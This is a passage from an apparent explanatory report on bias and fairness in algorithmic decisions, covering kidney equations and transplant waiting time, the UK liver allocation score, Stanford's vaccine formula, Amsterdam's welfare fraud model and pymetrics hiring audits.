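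| 2021, creatinine without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C without race | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 3.0 |

When race was removed from the creatinine equation, the gap in median error between Black participants and others more than doubled, but the gap in the share of estimates within 30% of the true value narrowed. That share rose from 85.1% to 87.2% for Black participants and fell from 89.5% to 86.5% for others. NIDDK considers the remaining bias acceptable for routine decisions but recommends also testing cystatin C when possible, especially near important cut-offs.

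The direction of the error matters more to a transplant candidate than its size. An estimate of kidney function that is too low starts a candidate's waiting time early, so the new creatinine equation tends to help Black candidates and may delay others. The size of this effect near the threshold is uncertain because only 14 of the 579 Black people in the comparison had a measured filtration rate below 30.

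### Restoring lost waiting time

The new equation did not restore the waiting time that candidates had already lost. According to OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*, its board voted unanimously in December 2022 to restore it, and the policy took effect on 5 January 2023. Transplant centres had a year to search their Black candidates' records for old test results. If a result was above 20 with the multiplier but would have been 20 or lower without it, the candidate's waiting time now started on the date of that test, even if the test came before registration. Poff gives the example of a candidate whose estimate falls from 22 to 19.

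The committees that drafted the policy first planned to make the search voluntary because they expected large centres to object to the work. Public comments overwhelmingly favoured a requirement, and the committees changed the plan. Some members wanted to exclude patients already on dialysis, arguing that doctors refer patients of every race too late. Others replied that an inflated estimate could itself cause a late referral, and the final policy included dialysis patients.

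Khazanchi and colleagues published the main evaluation in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates received credit between January 2023 and June 2025. They regained 51,061 years in total, with a median of 1.7 years each. The transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0). It then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 listings each month, but the rate for all other candidates fell equally fast, so the decline is not evidence that the benefit wore off.

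The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that 7,484 of the people who received credit had a transplant during the study. Some of them would have had one anyway, so this figure overstates the policy's effect. The transplant rate for other candidates did not change significantly. Moving one patient up the list moves others down, but the supply of kidneys was growing. Li (2024), in *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, counts 49,296 kidney transplants in the two years before the OPTN banned race-based estimates and 54,621 in the two years after. Other patients may have gained less from this growth than they would have without the policy.

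Li's report, which OPTN committees commissioned, covers the combined effects of the new equation and the restored waiting time. From before July 2022 to after, Black patients' share of all kidney transplants rose from 28.4% to 30.2%, and the share of Black recipients who had a transplant before needing dialysis rose from 11.5% to 15%.

| Group | Chance of a deceased-donor transplant within a year of listing | Deaths on the list per 100 patient-years |
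|---|---|---|
| Black | 23.7% → 26.9% | 5.1 → 4.3 |
| White | 20.6% → 21.8% | 6.4 → 5.2 |
| Hispanic | 23.0% → 23.9% | 5.8 → 4.1 |
| Asian | 18.0% → 21.3% | 5.0 → 4.5 |

The multiplier had never applied to Asian candidates, yet their chance of a transplant rose as much as Black candidates' did, so the before-and-after comparison can't separate the policy's effect from that of other changes. Deaths fell in every group, and Li cautions that the fall among Black candidates may have had other causes. The *JAMA Internal Medicine* study is better evidence on transplants because it looked for a sudden change when the credits began and found one only among Black candidates.

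Many Black candidates received no credit for lost waiting time. Glasgow (2026), in *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting List*, describes research by Jesse Schold of the University of Colorado in which 32% of Black candidates' listings received credit, a share that varied between centres. Some of the others had lost no time. But *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 Black patients whom one centre considered eligible, and only 109 received credit. The centre could not find the required laboratory records for 104. The rest had died, left the list or already had a transplant.

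The repair therefore worked best for patients who had seen doctors regularly before their kidneys failed. Schold notes that better access to care probably also meant better access to old test results. People who learned of their disease only when they needed emergency dialysis had no earlier test to recalculate, and the policy did not reach anyone a centre had never registered. It is also hard to check how thoroughly each centre searched, because the OPTN asked centres to attest that they had finished but, to avoid a delay, did not require them to list the candidates they had found eligible or ineligible.

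Even so, this correction was possible only because the rule was explicit. The multiplier was a known number, so anyone with a patient's old creatinine results could recalculate kidney function without it and find when the patient should have qualified. If individual doctors had instead tended to overestimate Black patients' kidney function, nobody could have redone those judgements years later without the bias.

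### The UK liver score

Until March 2018, the UK's transplant service offered livers to hospitals by geographic zone, and each hospital chose a patient mainly by need. The service, now called NHS Blood and Transplant, replaced this with a national ranking that tries to give each liver to the patient who would gain the most from it. Its *National Liver Offering Scheme* states two aims: more years of life from the available livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

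Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe how the ranking works. They used national records to build two statistical models, one predicting survival on the waiting list and the other predicting survival after a transplant. The Transplant Benefit Score combines the two. It uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, so a patient's score can differ from one liver to the next. In outline:

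benefit = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

The developers also simulated ranking patients by need alone (the first model) or by expected outcome alone (the second). Ranking by need can give a liver to someone too ill to survive long with it, while ranking by outcome can give it to someone who could safely have waited. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life.

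According to *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, the score applies only to livers donated after brain-stem death, and only after patients in more urgent or special categories have been considered. Hospitals still choose the recipients of livers from donors whose hearts had stopped.

The main complaint about the scheme is its effect on younger patients. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations object that the score counts only the first five years after a transplant. The developers lacked longer records when they designed the score.

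| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Years alive out of the next five, without a transplant | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Years alive out of the next five, with a transplant | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Benefit over five years | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Remaining years of life, without a transplant | 6 | 3 |
| Remaining years of life, with a transplant | 36 | 15 |
| Benefit over a lifetime | 30 | 12 |

The older patient gains about twice as much over five years and gets the liver, although the younger patient gains two and a half times as much over a lifetime. The younger patient does worse under the score because most of the benefit comes after the fifth year, and because someone likely to survive the next few years without a transplant has little to gain from one in that period.

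The patient organisations quote a 2024 modelling study by Attia and colleagues in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity*, which found that the score's predicted benefit rises with age. Older patients too healthy to meet the UK's minimum criteria for joining the list had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with severe disease. That result is hard to defend under any of the three principles the developers compared, and it suggests a fault in the models as well as in the time limit.

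After the scheme began, short-term mortality on the waiting list fell, and death rates became similar across age groups as more livers went to older patients. Compared with the hospital-by-hospital choices it replaced, the scheme reduced the age gap in deaths on the list but made it harder for younger patients to get a liver.

If the aim is to maximize years of life gained, the five-year limit is a measurement flaw. Removing it would raise an ethical question, because a score that counted every future year could push older patients far down the list. A society might reasonably decide that a 62-year-old who is close to death should come before a 30-year-old who can wait, even if the 30-year-old would gain more years.

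The score also leaves out how patients feel while they wait. Primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts, often appears before age 40, and a transplant is the only life-saving treatment. One patient waited over three years before having a transplant at 39, and was too ill to work by the second year. Even perfect predictions of survival would not reflect this. The omission comes partly from the principle, which defines benefit as survival, and partly from the lack of validated ways to compare quality of life across liver diseases.

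NHS Blood and Transplant had been adjusting the score before the patient groups wrote. Its *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) describes how an attempt to update the models produced unexpected results, which led the service's liver advisers to change the group of patients used as the calculation's baseline. The updated score took effect on 4 October 2022. According to its monitoring report, the service set the effect of one input, whether the patient was in hospital, to zero in May 2023. It also changed the scheme to deal with an unintended effect on patients with liver cancer.

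The service responded more broadly to the criticism by formally reviewing whether to keep the scheme. British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) announced the review to patients that March. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a statement from September 2025, describes the draft recommendations, which include a simpler score that no longer uses age as an unadjusted variable and that takes need into account, possibly with measures of quality of life. Patients would be able to appeal, and there would be a tool for calculating scores. The draft also acknowledged that some changes agreed more than five years earlier had never taken effect.

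The review was complete by the end of 2025. In *Medical Director Bulletin*, Manas (2025) names Ian Rowe, a co-author of the critical 2024 study, as one of two people leading the work to put the review into practice. In the bulletin, which covers December 2025 and January 2026, the new scheme is still to come.

The liver score was harder to inspect than the kidney equation. The patient organisations complained that the weight given to each input was unclear, and asked for independent peer review of the calculation. Outside researchers could still calculate scores for hypothetical patients and find implausible results, which they could not have done with a hospital team's private judgement.

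### Stanford's vaccine formula

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine in California used an algorithm to choose which staff would get its first COVID-19 vaccines. Its *COVID-19 Vaccine Media Kit* (2020) lists initial deliveries of 3,900 doses for its main hospital organisation and 975 for a second one.

The formula selected seven of the hospital's roughly 1,300 resident doctors and fellows for the first vaccinations, according to a letter by the chief residents cited in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine passes over front-line residents, fellows in initial vaccine allocation* (2020). Residents are qualified doctors still in training, and fellows are training in a specialty. Many worked 80 hours a week or more, and the hospital was recruiting them for its COVID-19 intensive care teams. Some senior doctors working from home received places ahead of them.

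Two of the formula's inputs, age and location, explain much of this result. *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents*, a ProPublica investigation republished by Talking Points Memo, quotes an email in which a chief resident relayed the explanation given to residents. They were young, which lowered their priority, and they had no assigned "location" to enter into the calculation.

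The formula used age because older people are more likely to become seriously ill with COVID-19, and workplace because it can indicate how often a staff member meets infected patients. But residents typically rotate between departments, so a single location describes their work badly. As a result, the formula had no usable measure of exposure for some of the most exposed people in the hospital, and their younger age also lowered their priority.

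Stanford called this a failure of execution. In a statement quoted in Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020), it said it had intended an "ethical and equitable process" and took full responsibility for the errors. The missing location fits that description. The balance between age and exposure was a more basic choice, because a hospital has to decide whether a 65-year-old at home or a 30-year-old working in intensive care should come first. Stanford changed that balance too, replacing the formula less than a week after residents protested on 18 December with a method that gave more weight to exposure in clinical settings, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020).

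The case is weak evidence about discrimination because residents are not a group that discrimination law protects and the error lasted only days. It does show how quickly people can challenge a formula when its results are easy to see. The chief residents could count their colleagues on the list and compare their own work with that of the people chosen. A Black kidney patient in 2010 with an estimate of 21 had no comparable way to notice the problem, because the laboratory result looked like an ordinary measurement and its effect on the patient's place in the queue came years later.

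## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

Amsterdam built Smart Check, a machine-learning model, to choose which welfare applications the city's investigators should examine. Unlike the kidney and vaccine formulas, it learned from past cases. The city tested it for bias before relying on it, found that it wrongly flagged too many migrants, and reweighted the training data to correct this. When the corrected model screened live applications in 2023, it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and the city abandoned it.

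Amsterdam had reason to be careful after the national childcare benefits scandal. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), by journalists with access to Amsterdam's system, reports that officials using algorithmic risk profiles wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years. Most were migrants or the children of migrants, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

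### Aims and design

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read every welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit homes unannounced. Payments may arrive late during an investigation. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to carry out fewer investigations, find a real problem in a higher share of them, and be less biased than its caseworkers were. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the underlying aim as keeping people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. In one document the city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

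The model was an explainable boosting machine. In its simplest form, this kind of model learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results:

total = constant + f₁(input 1) + f₂(input 2) + … + f₁₅(input 15)

The model then converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Because the total is a sum of separate parts, staff can see how much each input raised or lowered an applicant's score. Smart Check sent every application that scored above 0.56 for further investigation.

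The model's 15 inputs included the applicant's assets, the number of addresses on file and any earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality, age or postcode. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) warns developers that leaving out such attributes does not remove proxies for them.

The labels came from about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical account of the journalists' audit, points out two weaknesses. The city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation, so the model could learn any prejudice the investigators had. The data also covered only people the city had already chosen to investigate, who were a poor sample of ordinary applicants.

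According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, an enforcement employee would check whether a flagged case deserved investigation. A colleague would then investigate it, and a third official would decide whether to refuse it.

### Objections before the pilot

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that included benefit recipients and their advocates, did not approve it. Its criticism led the city to use fewer inputs and to drop age, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment because it affected citizens' fundamental rights. The council wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate. At that rate, any process that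 flags 7 applicants in 100 will flag at least 4 who have committed no fraud, although some of them may have made honest mistakes that need correcting.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted the council would ever have agreed, because it was too afraid of another scandal. But the council's view seems common among the people such systems assess. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly raised benefit recipients' trust in AI and did not change their basic rejection of it.

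Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city, objected to the planned correction because a model adjusted to treat migrants fairly overall could still treat migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, unfairly, and the city would struggle to detect this. He also doubted that a government may legitimately use citizens' past behaviour to judge what they will do.

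Better statistics could not have resolved that last objection. Narayanan (2025) argues more generally in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that a system may wrong people even when its error rates are equal across groups, for instance by denying them an explanation or an appeal. He thinks fairness measures can alert people to a problem but should never be used as constraints.

### The choice of measure

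The city decided to equalise the false positive share, which is the share of everyone in a group who is wrongly flagged. Needless investigations do harm, and officials wanted every group to bear that burden equally. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the efficiency of the model's predictions more than its effect on vulnerable groups. The false positive share is also easier to calculate, because the city needs only the flagged cases, whereas the false positive rate also requires knowing how many unflagged applicants had nothing to investigate.

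Lighthouse Reports published the first model's results on four measures.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Group with the higher figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

The model flagged non-Dutch applicants more often and was more likely to flag them wrongly. But a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, so an official who looked only at this measure, the false discovery rate, would have concluded that the model was biased against Dutch people.

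Much of this is due to different base rates. About 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants were labelled as worth investigating. These figures come from dividing each group's false positive share by its false positive rate, which gives the proportion with nothing to investigate (about 53% and 40%), and subtracting the result from 100%.

The choice of measure also changed the apparent size of the problem. The model was 29% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one when measured by the false positive share, and 70% more likely when measured by the false positive rate. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch false positive share to the Dutch level of 13.7%, the model would still have flagged about 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones.

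### How the city reweighted the data

Before the pilot, the city ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's chosen measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

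The city tried to correct only the bias related to nationality. Developers divided the training cases into four groups, by Western or non-Western nationality and by label, and changed the weight of each group. The table uses invented numbers to show a common way of setting the weights.

| Training cases | Actual number | Number if nationality and label were unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 40 | 50 | 1.25 |
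| Western, not worth investigating | 60 | 50 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 60 | 50 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 40 | 50 | 1.25 |

Each weight is the third column divided by the second. The developers then train the model again, and an error on a case with a weight of 1.25 counts about 1.5 times as much as an error on a case with a weight of 0.83. In the weighted data, half of each nationality group is labelled worth investigating. An input that only helps tell the two groups apart no longer helps predict the label, but an input that predicts the label within each group remains useful.

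Amsterdam's weights went in these directions. In testing, they made the false positive shares almost equal for Western and non-Western applicants, and for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved scrutiny.

After reweighting, the model was still more likely to wrongly flag men, and the difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants had widened substantially. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than people without children, and reweighting increased the difference. New weights can change how a model uses any of its inputs, so a correction for nationality can also raise the scores of groups it was not meant to affect. The city did not notice the effect on parents because it had not included parental status in its bias analysis.

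### Whether one measure must worsen as another improves

Lighthouse Reports compares the city's experience to whack-a-mole, saying that reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another". That claim is too strong, because the impossibility results from the COMPAS dispute do not prevent bias from falling by several definitions at once.

Three of the first model's four gaps disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants. Flagging fewer non-Dutch applicants could narrow those three but would probably widen the fourth, the gap in false discovery rates. More accurate predictions could narrow all four. Suppose better inputs had halved the first model's wrong flags and missed cases in each group. The gap in selection rates would have fallen from 18.5 to 15.6 percentage points, in false positive shares from 4.0 to 2.0, in false positive rates from 18.0 to 9.0, and in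 false discovery rates from 6.3 to 1.1.

Reweighting could not be expected to reduce the model's overall errors, because it mainly redistributes them between groups. The city would have needed better inputs or better labels to do that.

### The live pilot

In a pilot from June to August 2023, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications, and its flags now had consequences. The elected city council had learned of the project only that March, when officials were about to start the pilot.

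The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, a reversal of both earlier gaps. Applicants with children were also more likely to be wrongly flagged, according to the journalists' analysis.

The model also missed its other targets. It flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and its flags were barely more likely to be correct, so more people were wrongly flagged. The reversed nationality gap is therefore not evidence that migrants were better off. Non-Dutch applicants may have gone through at least as many needless investigations as under the caseworkers, while Dutch applicants went through even more.

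De Koning and others wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot instead. He later told the council he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the project to autumn 2024.

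### Why the correction failed

The best-supported explanation for the excess of flags is distribution shift combined with a low cut-off. Over half of the training cases were labelled "worth investigating", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. If half the training cases and 7% of ordinary applicants deserve investigation, and the inputs are related to the label in the same way in both populations, the model's scores can be adjusted for the lower base rate. A score of 0.56, the cut-off, means odds of 56 to 44 in the training data. Multiplying those odds by 7/93 gives a real chance of about 9%. To flag only people with at least a 56% chance, the city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.94. These figures are rough because 7% is the share caseworkers flagged, not the true base rate, but they suggest that 0.56 was far too low.

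Lighthouse Reports considers that problem easy to fix by raising the cut-off, but finds the reversed nationality gap harder to explain. One plausible but unproven cause is that the weights overcorrected. The city had set them to offset a difference between Western and non-Western people in past investigations. If that difference was smaller among ordinary applicants, the same weights would have biased the model against Western and Dutch applicants. The published results for the first model also come from data in which about half the people were worth investigating, so equal shares in similar data would have been weak evidence of equal shares among ordinary applicants.

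The labels may also have contributed. A flag counted as wrong if staff decided the case was not worth investigating. If staff judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, they would have upheld more flags against them, and the model would have appeared to make more mistakes about Dutch people even if it had treated both groups alike. The city had also investigated only some people and had sometimes judged their cases subjectively, so its training data had both of the defects that Blum and Stangl modelled. Reweighting may fail when the two occur together.

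Chance is another possible explanation, because 1,600 applications are few for comparing error rates between groups. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean about 98 wrongful flags instead of 80. The 95% confidence interval would then range from women being 8% less likely than men to be wrongly flagged to 61% more likely. The subgroups that worried de Zwart would have been even smaller.

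Accounts conflict on whether the pilot ran a human process in parallel with the model. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing the same applications. Lighthouse Reports' technical account says the model fully replaced the old process, which left the city unable to compare the two. The second account fits better with the plan in the Algorithm Register, under which an employee checks the label after the model assigns it. Unless caseworkers decided the same applications independently, nobody can tell whether they would have made fewer mistakes that summer or shown the same gaps.

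The audit was limited because privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and sent back totals. The city also could not fully reproduce its earlier results, although the differences did not change the overall findings.

### Different ways to satisfy a constraint

Even a correction that still worked in the pilot might not have achieved what the city wanted. In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Weerts (2026) criticises methods that maximise accuracy subject to a fairness constraint, because they place few or no restrictions on how the model meets that constraint. In an interview for Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, she said that there are "a billion ways" to select equal numbers of men and women, and that not all of them serve the reason for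 wanting equality.

The city could have equalised Smart Check's false positive shares by wrongly flagging 40 more Dutch applicants in every 1,000, which is levelling down. It could have flagged fewer non-Dutch applicants overall and missed some who were receiving too much and would later fall into debt. Or it could have found better evidence about non-Dutch applicants and stopped flagging those who had done nothing wrong. Each option satisfies the constraint, but only the last clearly serves the city's stated aims.

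Weerts recommends finding the cause of a gap between groups before trying to close it. Error rates can differ because the model predicts badly for one group, because base rates really differ, or because the labels are faulty, and a fairness constraint applies the same adjustment whatever the cause. If the labels are doubtful, equalising error rates may change how many people the model selects from a group without making it better at selecting the right ones.

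When data come from past inspections, she usually favours collecting new cases at random. In Amsterdam, random checks would have given the developers a realistic base rate and helped them see whom the old process had missed. They would also have meant investigating people nobody suspected, which the city was trying to avoid. Weerts interviewed 14 data professionals in the Dutch public and semi-public sector. None reported using standard debiasing methods, and several were reluctant to, so few organisations there may repeat Amsterdam's experiment.

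Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) concludes that risk profiling by European governments has systematically led to human rights violations, including in social security. Weerts told Cursor that she partly agrees with Amnesty's case for ending such profiling altogether, but thinks a carefully built system could be acceptable in some cases. She also questions whether such systems are worth their cost, and suggests the money might be better spent on preventing fraud.

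### Bias among the caseworkers

While developing Smart Check, the city also measured bias in its existing process, which organisations rarely do. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch nationals than non-Dutch nationals. Without the correction, the first model would probably have introduced a bias against migrants that the human process did not show on this measure. In the pilot, the corrected model was also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The doubt about harsher judgements of non-Dutch applicants also applies to the caseworker figures, because the city relied on its investigators to decide which of the caseworkers' flags were wrong.

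When the city abandoned the model, it went back to those caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, said he found this difficult because returning to the old process also meant choosing a biased system. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always thought so. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

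## Hiring models trained to pass the four-fifths rule

American sellers of hiring software have a ready-made measure of fairness in the four-fifths rule, whereas Amsterdam had to choose its own. Under the rule, a group's impact ratio should be at least 0.8. The startup pymetrics, founded in 2013, promised employers that each of its models would pass this test before screening anyone. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) compared an AI audit to the safety tests on a new car and said companies must correct a model that falls short before using it.

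### How pymetrics built a model

Applicants to companies that use pymetrics play a set of online games, most of them the same for every job. The twelve core games come from psychology experiments and are meant to measure traits such as trust, planning and willingness to take risks. The model receives only measurements of how the applicant played, not a résumé, name or photograph.

Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues describe in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* how the company made a separate model for each job, using three sets of players.

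| Set | Who was in it | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| In group | Usually 50 to 100 of the employer's best current staff in that job | Examples of people to look for |
| Out group | Past players from the pymetrics database, sampled to resemble likely applicants | A comparison for the in group |
| Bias group | Usually over 10,000 past players who had reported their race and gender, with each group equally represented | Testing the finished model for adverse impact |

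The model learned which patterns of play separated the in group from the out group, and scored each new applicant by how closely they resembled the in group. Typically, pymetrics did not recommend anyone below the 50th percentile and highly recommended anyone above the 70th.

The model was therefore trained to identify applicants who resembled people the employer had already hired and rated highly. If past managers had hired few Black staff or underrated them, the model could learn those patterns even though race was not an input.

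Pymetrics applied the fairness rule when choosing between models. Developers searched for the combination of game measurements that best identified the in group while keeping pass rates in the bias group close together. They could release a model only if its lowest impact ratio was at least 0.8 at both the 50th and the 70th percentile. If no model met that standard, pymetrics could ask the employer to reconsider which staff to use as examples, or give up. The company said it also tested released models on real applicants and replaced any that failed.

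### The outside audit

In the summer of 2020, pymetrics paid four researchers at Northeastern University to check these claims. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues report in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* that the company paid the university the full amount in advance as a grant, and that the researchers kept the right to publish whatever they found. Four pymetrics employees are co-authors of the later conference paper, which says the employees did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results.

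The auditors examined the company's code and the records of seven completed models, along with the data for one of them. They confirmed that the code calculated impact ratios correctly for two genders and five racial or ethnic groups, and that training did not use demographic information. They also tried to get a biased model to pass the test by supplying manipulated data about current employees. Every attempt failed because the code either blocked the model or found a different one that passed.

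The software did not stop a data scientist from uploading an untested model. Pymetrics relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection. The auditors also checked how pymetrics filled in missing game results, since some groups had more missing results than others. Other ways of filling them in made little difference to the impact ratios.

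The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, but they had agreed in advance not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or test groups defined by both race and gender, such as Black women. They did not examine whether the games predict job performance. They also could not establish whether the bias group resembled the people who would apply for any particular job. They thought the company's later tests on real applicants were a reasonable safeguard against a mismatch, but those tests were also outside the audit.

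### Results for real applicants

Outsiders gained access to records of real applicants several years later. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained the results of about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people submitted between December 2018 and December 2022 for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

Pooled across all positions, the results pass the four-fifths rule. The models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. Staff at pymetrics had earlier published similar pooled results.

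The researchers then tested each position separately. They counted a position as showing adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
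|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Hundreds of tests will produce some differences by chance, so these counts include a correction designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of the positions flagged. Chance might account for around four of the 82 positions. Without the correction, the number for Black applicants is 136.

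The affected positions made up a tenth of the total but received a quarter of Black applicants' applications, because they attracted many applications overall. If the hiring models had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have got through, or about 7% of all the applications they made. The problem affected 16.7% of the computing and mathematical positions tested, but only 3.1% of those in sales.

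Gender gaps were rarer, with adverse impact against women in 17 positions. But when the researchers examined combinations of race and gender, which the audit had excluded, they found that 44% of Black women's applications and 35% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact against them. Part of this increase comes from the method, because each group is compared with the group selected at the highest rate, and comparing more groups tends to produce lower ratios.

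### How pooling hides a gap

A simple example with invented numbers shows how a vendor can pass overall while one of its models fails.

| | Job A | Job B | Both jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| White applicants recommended | 50 | 60 | 110 |
| Black applicants | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Black applicants recommended | 35 | 60 | 95 |
| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

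A Black applicant for job A does not benefit from equal treatment of applicants for job B, possibly at another company. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out across jobs. In a *Q&A* interview with Smith (2026), Sarah Bana describes a model that selects too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, and says the study found roughly this pattern.

Pooling can also create the appearance of discrimination. Suppose an employer accepts 80% of applicants for job A and 40% for job B, with the same rates for white and Black applicants. If 80 of 100 white applicants choose job A and 80 of 100 Black applicants choose job B, the pooled acceptance rates are 72% and 48%, giving an impact ratio of 0.67. Testing each job separately avoids both mistakes, but it leaves fewer applicants in each test, which makes small gaps harder to detect. US guidelines tell employers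 to measure adverse impact separately for each job.

### Why models that passed could still fail

The results of the audit and the 2026 study are compatible, because the audit checked that models passed the four-fifths rule on the bias group, while the study measured what happened to applicants. Applicants for a particular finance job in London may play the games differently from a balanced sample of past players from many employers, which is another case of distribution shift.

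A model could also pass the rule narrowly in the bias group and then fail it among actual applicants. A model that recommended 50% of white players and 41% of Black players in the bias group would have passed with a ratio of 0.82. If only 39% of the Black applicants for the actual job had scored high enough, the ratio would have fallen to 0.78.

Bana suspects that behaviour in the games is a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and she points out that someone living in poverty may approach risk differently from someone who has never missed a meal. She adds that the workforces used to train the models were probably not very diverse. Both are plausible, but she says the study contains no causal evidence.

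### What the records cannot show

The study cannot show whether the fairness rule helped. Developers discarded models that failed on the bias group, so the records contain no applicants screened without the rule. The gaps might have been much larger without the rule. Testing this would require applying the discarded models, or new ones trained on the same employees without the rule, to the same applicants.

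The records also contain no human decisions to compare with the models. Bommasani and colleagues cite an experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to large American companies and found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. That 7% and the 10.6% measure different things, because Kline and colleagues made their invented applicants equally qualified, while the pymetrics study had no measure of how well its applicants could do the job.

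About 60% of applicants have no recorded race, partly because employers could choose not to let pymetrics ask for it. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted adverse impact, since they could not test positions with too little data. The applicants who reported their race might also differ from those who did not, which could make the ratios too high or too low. Only about 35% of the applicants who gave a country named the United States, so some of the positions may not be subject to the four-fifths rule.

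Even in the United States, adverse impact is a reason to investigate an employer but doesn't prove illegality, because the employer can still defend the practice as a business necessity. The researchers had no evidence on whether the models picked better workers or whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well.

### Repeated rejection by one vendor

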